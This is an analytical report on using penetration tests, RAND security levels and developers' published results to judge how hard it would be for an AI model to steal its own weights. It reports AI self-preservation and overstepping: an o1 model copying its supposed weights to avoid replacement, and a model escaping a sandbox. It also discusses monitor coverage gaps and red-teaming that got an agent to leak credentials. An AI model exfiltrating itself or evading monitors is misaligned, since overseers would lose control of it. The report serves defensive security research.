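# Penetration tests of AI developers as evidence on whether a model could steal its own weights

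## What is being asked, and why look to penetration tests?

Self-exfiltration is an AI model's theft of its own weights, moving them out of a protected network without permission. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Nobody has publicly reported a model taking its own weights out of a developer's systems, so there is no record of attempts and results to show how hard it would be. Penetration tests do produce such a record. In a penetration test, a company authorises people to attack its systems, within agreed limits, to find out whether and how an attacker could break in. The question is whether the results of such tests, on the systems that store and run AI models, can put a bound on the difficulty of self-exfiltration.

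### Weights and the machines that hold them

A model has an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in them. An engineer could memorise the architecture, but the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: the training data, the improvements in method, and the computing time, which by one estimate cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids those costs. To use them, the thief needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a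 token is a word or a piece of one).

Weights are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object, and a developer can gather the copies onto guarded servers. The difficulty is that weights are useful only while a machine is computing with them. RAND lists five environments that need protection: the clusters that train a model, the research systems on which staff adjust and study it, the deployment for the company's own staff, the servers that answer requests from the public, and the premises of any other organisation that runs the model independently. Machines that run a trained model are called inference servers.

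Some of these machines belong to other companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the company's main commercial models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as on its own service, and a version for national security customers on two classified Amazon clouds. Developers also keep variants that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, mentions models without safeguards and models that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study the result. Each variant has its own weights. The essay treats internally deployed models as possible insider threats.

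When a model works as an agent, writing and running code towards a goal, the code does not normally run on the machine that holds the model's weights. A contributor to the online discussion *But have the weights left the server* says that usually an inference server computes the model's replies, a scaffold server tracks the task and passes the replies along, and an execution server runs the code. An agent can therefore break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which its code runs, without reaching its weights. The discussion followed a 2026 incident, which Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* recounts, in which an OpenAI model hacked its way out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The person who started the discussion demanded proof that no weights had left. Several people who replied thought it very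 unlikely that any had, reasoning that the servers are separate, though one of them conceded that the separation was a guess.

### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

*Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* reproduces alignment researcher Jan Leike's rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. Once it runs on someone else's, the developer has to find that machine's owner and ask them to cooperate, and the owner may not answer or may refuse. Meanwhile, the model is easy to copy, and recalling it would require finding and securing every copy and backup, which Leike thinks is likely impossible.

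RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. These cases show that leaked weights cannot be recovered, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model could steal its own weights, because people leaked both models.

Irreversibility also limits how anyone can learn about the problem. A bank can estimate card fraud from last year's losses and adjust, but a developer that waited for its weights to be stolen before estimating the rate of theft would already have suffered the loss it wanted to prevent.

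### Forms of testing

Penetration tests vary in length and in where they start. A red-team exercise is a longer test in which the team imitates a particular adversary, pursues a goal such as reaching the weights, and tries to avoid detection. An assumed-breach test starts with access inside the network, such as an employee's account, and examines what an attacker could do from there. This comes closest to the position of a deployed model, which is already running on the developer's machines.

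Whatever its form, a penetration test shows whether the team reached its goal and whether the defenders noticed. Security staff usually treat the results as a list of faults to repair. This report uses them as data about how hard the system is to beat, which is a less common and more demanding use.

### The links in the chain

RAND describes weight theft as breaching defences to gain access to the weights and exfiltrate them. A model that steals its own weights has to do more after that. In the pathway Anthropic sets out, the model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up the software it needs to act there, and buys or steals computing power to keep itself running. It also has to avoid detection for long enough to do this.

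| Link | What has to happen | What a penetration test can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | The attacker gets to a machine or store that holds them | Directly; this is the ordinary business of a test |
| Read them | The attacker obtains them in usable, unencrypted form | Directly, if the target has the same protection as real weights |
| Move them out | The whole file, or nearly all of it, leaves the network | Directly, if the rules let the team try, preferably with a harmless decoy file |
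| Run them elsewhere | The attacker finds hardware and keeps the model working | Nothing |
| Avoid being stopped in time | The defenders fail to notice, or act too late | In part, and best when the defenders do not know that a test is under way |

Researchers often study one step of weight theft by assuming the attacker succeeds at the others. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) starts with an attacker who has already compromised the server and holds unencrypted weights, and considers only how to send them out over the network. It treats a partial copy as far less valuable than a whole one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise assumes the attacker has complete control of the inference server. Neither starting point includes an estimate of how likely an attacker is to get that far, which a penetration test could provide.

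A little probability shows why a single link is worth measuring. For one attempt to remove the weights,

P(theft) = P(reach) × P(read, given reach) × P(move out, given read),

where each factor includes the chance that nobody stops the attacker at that stage. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Suppose, to invent a figure, that an attacker who can already read the weights gets them out at most one time in ten. Then the whole theft succeeds in at most one attempt in ten, even if reaching and reading them is trivial. The bound covers a single attempt. RAND attaches the same caution to its own estimates, since many attempts raise the chance that one of them succeeds.

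The formula assumes an attempt, and a penetration test cannot show whether a model would make one, since testers attack because they are paid to. Leike notes that a model that could exfiltrate itself might not choose to, and he treats whether it would as a question about its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour follows its developer's intent. He adds that a person inside or outside the company might also instruct a model to do it. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that an attempt would most likely be an egregious workaround for some obstacle in a long task, with no hidden plan behind it.

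Other experiments address motive. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* quotes an early result from December 2024. Testers let OpenAI's o1 model find memos that described it as misaligned and due for replacement, and in 2% of cases it tried to copy its supposed weights and overwrite the new model. The weights were fake and the test involved no real defences, so the 2% measures only how often that model tried in that staged setting.

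A penetration test also can't show whether a model would survive outside the developer's systems. Anthropic thought in February 2026 that sustaining such an operation while avoiding detection was probably near or beyond the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Leike pictures an escaped model paying its cloud bills from some economic niche, perhaps a criminal one, while its abilities fall behind the state of the art. This gap in the evidence matters less than it seems to, because much of the damage is possible as soon as the weights are out, and testers can try the steps up to that point. As Anthropic points out, other thieves can take a copy from a poorly secured outside server, even if the model's own operation collapses.

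A model could also cause trouble without its weights being stolen. A commenter on the Hugging Face incident pointed out that the software around an agent could move elsewhere without the weights and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the developer's own servers. Anthropic treats a model running without authorisation inside the company as a separate pathway. A good result on weight security is not evidence that either has been prevented.

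### Missing outcomes, and what stands in for them

No model is known to have exfiltrated itself, but models may never have tried, may have failed without anyone noticing or publishing it, or may have succeeded undetected. RAND warns that most advanced intrusions by human attackers last for years before discovery, so an analysis that counts only detected operations will underestimate how feasible they are. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. The record also soon becomes outdated, because it covers only models less capable than the next one. And no developer can responsibly run the full experiment on real weights, since a success would be a real self-exfiltration.

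Where test results are missing, people rely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored the feasibility of 38 ways of attacking weights from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The scores are rough averages. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the entries, and they disagreed more about the most capable attackers than about the least capable. The scores are careful opinions, but they don't show whether anyone has tried these attacks.

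Developers' assessments also rely on judgement. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report says that weight security, combined with sandboxing and monitors that can block actions, makes any given attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed". Both that report and Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 grade weight security as a weak mitigating factor against self-exfiltration. The grade for monitoring of internal use fell from moderate in the February report to weak in the Mythos Preview report. Outsiders can see how the grades change, but they can't turn "somewhat unlikely" into a number.

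Outsiders learn little more by reasoning from the design of the defences. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts ten weight-security controls in Anthropic's report and notes that the company redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Another commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, finds that much of the August report's case on misalignment treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence, on the premise that models are unlikely to act covertly without detection. That premise may well be right for current models, but it would have to be false for a model to steal its own weights unnoticed, so the argument is weakest for the case that matters most here.

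Engineers face a similar difficulty with a reactor design that has never melted down. They estimate the risk of a meltdown from parts that have failed, or that they can make fail on a test bench. Anyone forecasting self-exfiltration has the same reason to look for a step whose outcomes can be measured, and the obvious candidates are reaching, reading and moving the weights.

### What success and failure imply

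If a test team gets a decoy file out of the network, then a path existed on that day, from that starting point. The developer will presumably close it and may find others like it. The result puts an upper limit on how hard the theft is for people like the testers, but it applies to a model only if the model could have done what they did. For example, if the team got in by following an employee into a building, the finding is serious for the company but close to irrelevant to whether a model could steal its own weights.

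If the team fails, a path may still exist, because nobody can try every one. The failure shows only that these people did not find a path with the access and time they had. That is evidence that finding one is difficult for them and for any attacker who could do no more than they could, but it isn't evidence about an attacker who could do more.

A failed test can count as reassurance about a model only if the model has no option, access or effort that the testers lacked. This report calls that the transfer condition. Options are the moves an attacker is able and free to make, so they depend on rules as well as skill. For example, a team that has promised not to touch live customer traffic has given up an option that a model might use. Access is where the attacker starts and what it is already allowed to do there. Effort covers time and the number of attackers, and five people working for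 a month may put in far less of it than many copies of a model. The inference can still hold if the model is worse than the testers at any number of things, but a single relevant advantage is enough to invalidate it.

Assumed-breach tests can underestimate a model because the testers are given their position inside the network. A model that had reached the same position on its own would already have beaten some defences, and might do better against the next ones than people who had beaten none. Leike makes a related point about harm, which is that tighter security makes self-exfiltration harder, so the models that still succeed will be more capable.

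## What do security levels promise, and against whom?

A failed penetration test shows that a system withstood the people who attacked it. Its value as evidence depends on how those people compare with the attacker the developer is worried about. The usual vocabulary for this comparison comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level promises that a system can probably stop attackers up to a given class, but the evidence for that promise is mostly expert judgement. The framework recommends penetration testing as one of many security measures, not as the way to find out which level a developer has reached.

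### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attacking operations by their staff, time, money and expertise, and by what the attackers already have when they begin.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget up to | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
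| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The outsiders in the first three classes start with no access to the organisation. Attackers in the top two can draw on a state's resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

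Insiders fit the scale awkwardly because OC3 groups them with criminal syndicates. An insider such as a senior member of the research team has far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but significant access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore be well defended against syndicates and still be vulnerable to insiders, or the reverse.

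The table also allows a rough comparison between the effort in a penetration test and the effort of an attacker. Ten people working for six months, as in OC3, put in five person-years, and 100 people working for a year put in 100. A team of five working for a month puts in five person-months, less than a tenth of the OC3 figure. On effort alone, that team's failure is evidence about OC2 attackers but only weak evidence about OC3. A developer can narrow the gap by giving the testers source code, design documents or a starting account, which an outsider might need months to obtain. But it can't give a private team a state's legal cover or the power to tap a telephone network.

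By definition, each class of attacker includes all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that this combines several qualities into one scale, and advises readers whose attacker doesn't fit to choose the nearest class and adjust. A model inside a developer's network needs such an adjustment, because it might have something like an insider's access without a syndicate's money.

### Thirty-eight ways to get at the weights

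RAND lists 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) in nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as compromising machine-learning software. The other four cover isolated networks and eavesdropping, physical access, suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted job candidates.

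RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully on a real system, if most of the experts who commented considered it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. The list is therefore good evidence that these attacks can happen, but for how often they succeed, RAND relied on the experts' scores. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

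| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access, for example by gaining higher privileges | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gaining digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, an amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and using a zero-day, while a criminal syndicate has a 60–80% chance. In the second row, which is the closest to an assumed-breach test, the experts thought an OC3 attacker would expand its access more than 80% of the time. A disconnected network is much harder to reach. Even a standard state operation has only a 20–40% chance of crossing the gap, though a top-priority one has a 60–80% chance.

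None of these figures is an estimate for an AI developer. RAND told its experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, roughly SL1. But when an attack vector targeted a particular defence, the experts were to assume that the defence was in place, so the figures in the air-gap row are for a company with an air gap. A developer that had invested heavily in internal barriers would hope that intruders expanded their access much less than 80% of the time, and it could check this directly with an assumed-breach test on its own network.

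RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain, so a score also covers less than a complete theft. The estimate includes the chance that the vulnerability exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. It is somewhat unclear which attacker the score describes. The note under the table refers to a single arbitrary actor from the class, while the longer explanation of the scores refers to the actor in the class who is best at that attack. In a class as mixed as OC3, the chances for these two actors could differ widely.

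The way RAND collected the scores limits how much we can conclude from the experts' agreement. The experts first gave estimates, then saw RAND's tentative scores and commented on them, and finally discussed them in workshops. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of scarce expert time, but people who react to a number they've been shown tend to end up near it, so the final agreement is not 32 independent opinions. RAND did overrule experts who called an attack infeasible when that class of attacker was known to have carried it out. A known case proves that the chance of success is above zero, but not how far above, because nobody has counted the failures.

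RAND found that experts' opinions varied relatively little on ordinary computer intrusion but a great deal on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. On the AI-specific vectors, the experts mostly agreed that they were very uncertain. One of these vectors, prompt-triggered code execution, in which input to a model causes code to run, scores 2 for amateurs, 3 for OC2 and 4 for everyone above. RAND marked it as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly. Self-exfiltration would presumably be mostly a computer intrusion, the area where experts agreed most about human attackers. But it would also depend on AI-specific weaknesses, about which they were least confident, and in 2024 they were scoring people rather than models.

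### From scores to levels

RAND used a simple rule to turn the scores into security levels, then adjusted the rule in consultation with the experts. A measure against an attack belongs in the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 for the three weakest classes, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so protection against them starts at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors first score above 1 at OC4.

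The cut-off is more generous to attackers than it looks. A score of 1 allows a success rate of up to 20%, and an attacker can try more than one method. If five such attacks each worked a fifth of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

That figure is a worst case. RAND describes these vectors as likely infeasible for the weaker classes of attacker, and a criminal syndicate presumably has almost no chance of seizing a data centre by armed break-in. But the scale gives the same score to an attack that never works and to one that works one time in six.

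The definitions of the security levels give no percentages. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The wording gets weaker as the attackers get stronger, and it applies to each operation separately. Suppose an SL4 system stopped nine in ten OC4 operations, an invented figure but a fair reading of "most". Ten independent operations would then have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and states can mount many more than ten in a year.

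Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum for stopping the matching attackers. A level can therefore mean either that the system stops those attackers or that the developer has installed the listed measures. A developer can install all of them and still not stop the attackers. For example, RAND notes that a single extra copy of the weights with weaker protection can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. It describes the benchmarks as a rough tool for calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

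The experts agreed closely on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed on basic points. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to something like the low tens, which others thought unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Tests can check predictions about what would happen in an attack, but a private company cannot hire an OC5 operation, so they could settle these disagreements only for less capable attackers.

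In RAND's follow-up of July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels for weights, renamed them WSL1 to WSL5, and added five more for research know-how. They again relied on experts, 20 of them this time. Each expert rated an attack on a binary scale, and the team combined the ratings and converted the result to a five-point scale. The score reflects how many experts considered an attack feasible, so it is not comparable with the scores in the 2024 table, which also run from 1 to 5 but stand for a probability of success.

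### What testing each level asks for

Testing gets more demanding as the levels rise, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. At SL1, RAND lists only internal reviews. SL2 adds mandatory external reviews and a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report faults. RAND calls red-teaming an essential practice and introduces it at SL2 in a fairly basic form.

The testing requirements increase most at SL3, where the benchmark calls for ongoing penetration testing, tests of the buildings as well as the networks, and an advanced red-team exercise. The exercise requires an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and expanded access to the systems. The team should test insider threats and pay attention to the weights and to the systems that verify users' identities. The funding and access make up for some of the difference in effort between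 testers and real attackers. RAND says that a developer at SL3 must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, perhaps because they have spent more time studying the system than its builders have.

SL4 is the most relevant to self-exfiltration because it adds manual and automated attempts to exfiltrate weights. It also calls for ongoing research into attacks on the interfaces through which staff and software use the weights, and for experience in dealing with intelligence agencies. SL5 adds a proactive search for crucial vulnerabilities such as zero-days.

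The benchmark tables specify who should test and what they should look at, but not what result the developer must achieve. If an elite team reached the weights in a week, the developer would still have completed the exercise specified for SL3. It would presumably fix what the team found, but the fixes would need their own test before anyone could say which attackers they stop.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A penetration test of such a system can show which layers the team got through, as well as whether it reached the weights. A developer should be much less confident in its defences if the team crossed three of four layers than if it crossed none, even though it failed to reach the weights in both cases.

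### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into something a developer can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft. The task force wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and developers to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It drew on security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It thanks senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

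The draft describes a network with no outside connections for developing, training and internally using models. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and only software the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, which is meant to make stealing the weights take impractically long, even if nobody notices the attempt. Testers would therefore need to look for a route out of the enclave that avoids the limited connection, and would learn little from showing that they could reach that connection.

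The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is intended mainly for a company close to automating AI research completely. Models there would write and run experiments all day, and the draft confines this work to restricted environments outside the enclaves. It classes misaligned models that might exfiltrate themselves as a distinct form of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues reason that defences against states provide much of the same protection.

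The draft calls for little testing. It is an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, meaning that it repeats existing controls and adds guidance to them. One of those controls requires an organisation to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The draft adds guidance on limiting and monitoring outbound data but doesn't set the frequency, describe the tests or define a passing result. Its guidance on hardware is more specific. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer should check a sample to confirm that the host computer cannot read the chips' protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

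The SL5 draft has no separate control for penetration testing, probably because this version covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and a developer can commission a test in far less time. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security government baselines, and a later version may take its testing requirements from those. Who should certify the result is a harder question. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its facilities, and the task force lists as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An independent test with a published result would be one way to address this.

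### The scope of Anthropic's ASL-3

Companies' safety policies often set security requirements by naming the attackers that a model needs protection from, and RAND designed its levels to fit such policies. In February 2026 Anthropic applied one tier of this kind, ASL-3, to its most capable models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Earlier versions of the company's policy defined the tier by a goal and a list of required controls. Anthropic found the lists too rigid and dropped them, but kept the goal. This makes evidence about outcomes more important, because outsiders can no longer compare the company's controls with a list it has promised to follow.

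Anthropic's goal is for the weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them. The attackers in scope include cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it, for instance by using new kinds of attack or compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days.

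The last exclusion is for "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these by access, regardless of skill, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access to them. A gifted hacker in the marketing department would not count as one unless she had such access or could request it.

The shared number can mislead people into equating ASL-3 with RAND's SL3. An SL3 system should probably stop all OC3 attackers, including a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems. ASL-3 covers the criminal groups and the insiders without such access, but not that researcher. Of the OC3 attackers, the researcher has the most in common with a model running on the developer's servers, whether or not one calls the model an insider. Anthropic built its security monitoring to catch outside attackers and malicious human insiders, and says only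 that it "may limit misaligned model actions internally as well".

A test that stayed within the ASL-3 scope would leave out the same people the standard leaves out. If a team imitating a criminal group failed to reach the weights, Anthropic would have evidence that its security meets the promise it made. It would have much less evidence about an attacker who started from a system that processes the weights, because neither the promise nor the test would cover one.

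### Who counts as an insider at a cloud company?

Anthropic's main models also run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees manage the data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, and Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, have publicly disagreed about whether ASL-3 commits Anthropic to stopping those employees from stealing model weights, and whether its security measures would stop them.

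Karnofsky considered partners' employees in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them and was broadly keeping to the letter and spirit of its standard. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. He also objected to reading too much into the exclusions, since Anthropic might still treat a theft of the weights by somebody outside the scope as a security incident.

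Habryka welcomed the clarification but thought the claim of strong protection was unlikely to be true, assuming that most data-centre managers and executives at these companies had no authorised access. Any who did would fall under the exclusion. He estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, though he conceded the number might be only tens, depending on whom Anthropic regarded as authorised. Many of them clearly worked outside Anthropic and had interests that conflicted with the company's, and he didn't think a reader of the policy would expect "insiders" to include them. He sympathised somewhat with the difficulty of drawing these lines, but the two ended the exchange without agreeing.

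Part of this disagreement is about words, and the February 2026 definition doesn't resolve it. "Access to systems that process model weights" could mean permission to log in, as Karnofsky's reading requires, or it could include a technician's ability to open the cabinet, so Habryka's complaint about clarity is fair. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and both men offered impressions. With a cloud company's consent, testers could start from a technician's position and see how far they got. Anthropic would first have to decide which reading was correct, because a team imitating an in-scope attacker needs to know where it may start.

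### Where security stands now

Anthropic says that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This is believable because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Its claim to stop most other attackers needs more support. In the February report, that support is mainly a list of controls and an attempt to align the programme broadly with general security standards such as ISO 27001. Following such a standard suggests orderly management, but it doesn't establish that ten professionals with a million dollars would fail to get the weights.

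Outside assessments are clearest about SL5, the top level. In 2024 RAND judged that it was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, whereas the draft standard calls for the AI chip to control it. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. Such evidence can show that a developer has not reached a level, because a necessary part is missing, but not that it has reached one.

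Assessments of the lower security levels are vaguer. Many of RAND's experts understood that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially those at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting research know-how. None of these judgements is based on a count of attempts and failures.

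*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* treats the move from SL3 to SL4, and the groundwork for SL5, as a matter of making covert exfiltration take days or years instead of minutes or hours. This is narrower than RAND's definition, which covers every route to the weights, but it is easier to measure because testers can time the exfiltration of a decoy file.

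## What have AI developers tested, published and withheld?

No AI developer is known to have released a full report of a penetration test of its weight storage, including the testers' starting position, the time they had and whether they got a copy of the weights out. Anthropic has published results for tests of nearby systems and a list of ten controls that protect its weights, but no results from tests of those controls. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less. Unpublished tests may well exist, because companies commonly show summaries of penetration tests to large customers under confidentiality agreements.

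### Tests with published results

The published results that come closest all concern Anthropic.

| Target | Tester and starting position | Time and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cloud credentials | Anthropic staff; an employee's coding agent | 25 attempts, February 2026 | 24 successes |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | A staff member of the evaluator METR, embedded at Anthropic | Three weeks, February–March 2026 | Several new vulnerabilities, some since patched |
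| The AI supervisor used in that monitoring | Anthropic; prepared records of agents misbehaving | Published February 2026 | Caught 91% of 187, all of 37, 98% of 46 and all of 5 |
| Filters against bioweapons questions | Anthropic's automated attack system, given the same questions as human bounty hunters | 24–48 hours, published October 2026 | Matched or beat the best human in 24 of 24 comparisons |

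According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an internal red-team exercise in February 2026 got the company's coding agent to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 repeated one attack, so the 96% success rate measures how reliably that attack worked and is little evidence about attacks in general. The exercise did not involve weight storage, but stolen credentials can be a step towards reaching it. Two of Anthropic's ten controls are meant to make stolen credentials useless on an unapproved device or from an unapproved network. A longer exercise could have used the credentials to test those controls.

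Tests of monitoring help show whether defenders would notice a theft in time. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that reads the work of its internal coding agents and flags suspicious actions. The company tested it on four sets of records, most of them artificial, and it caught 91% to 100% of the attacks. The chance of catching an attack in practice is lower, because the supervisor doesn't check everything. For more than 90% of staff, it ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands. If an isolated bad action had a 10% chance of being checked and a 91% chance of being caught when checked, the supervisor would flag it about 9% of the time (0.10 × 0.91).

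Actual coverage was higher because each check includes everything the agent has done so far in a task, but Anthropic gave no exact figure. The supervisor raised around 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these flags, and a researcher read the summaries and roughly 20 full transcripts.

Unlike prepared attack records, a human tester can adapt to the monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that the tester found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has patched some of them. Of the published exercises, this is the most like an assumed-breach test by an outsider. It shows that a skilled person with inside access could find gaps despite the monitoring's good score on prepared attacks. But a forecaster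 would want to know how many of the tester's attempts the monitoring caught, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show that.

Anthropic's most carefully counted result is about a different defence, the filters that block help with biological weapons. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, compares an automated attack system with people competing for bounties. Both tried to get answers to eight questions past three generations of the filters. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking a day or two where the bounties had run for weeks or months. The result is not direct evidence about weight theft, but it shows that Anthropic can publish a count of attempts alongside a human benchmark. It is also a reason to think a model might find weaknesses that bounty hunters miss.

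Anthropic also has its own models attack the sandboxes in which agents run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this testing as ongoing and gives no success rate. The company also reviewed recent internal evaluations run inside its sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside resources, though models had exploited various configuration mistakes.

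### Certificates and bounties

Companies' security pages usually feature certificates more prominently than tests. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls. Type 1 covers their design on one date, and Type 2 covers how they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI. Auditors check that a control exists and that staff follow it, which they can do without attacking it. Anthropic has tried to align its programme with these standards.

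METR's experience shows that a security audit can miss serious weaknesses. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) says its controls had helped it gain a SOC 2 Type 1 certificate. But in March 2026 an attacker stole one of its API keys, the codes that let software use a model, from a server a researcher was running outside METR's own infrastructure. Over three weeks the thief used model credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work also involves very heavy usage and many odd error messages. An auditor could have examined METR's official systems thoroughly without learning that the server existed.

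Bug bounties and disclosure programmes collect reports of faults from anyone who looks for them. Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in its coding product this way between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each report proves that a fault existed, but nobody counts the people who looked and found nothing, so the reports can't be used to calculate a success rate. The programmes also tend to cover public products, since a developer has good reason not to invite strangers to attack the machines that hold its weights.

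METR's second incident shows that one failed search for a flaw is weak evidence that none exists. In May 2026, hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. One of those systems had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including data from sensitive models that METR had accidentally put in the database. The hackers tried that system in passing and, as far as METR can tell, missed the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it, and received a bounty.

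### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, a security company, would simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised its highest bug bounty to $100,000. Simulated attacks are the right sort of testing, but the announcement included no results.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's, for models that reach particular capabilities. These are targets, so they don't show which level the company has reached. xAI went further in its August 2025 risk management framework, asserting that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state thief. A test result would be the natural way to support that claim.

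Meta has released the weights of many of its models, so theft is a concern only for the models it keeps closed. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to restrict access to models above a certain level of risk and to protect them against exfiltration, but the framework again includes no test results.

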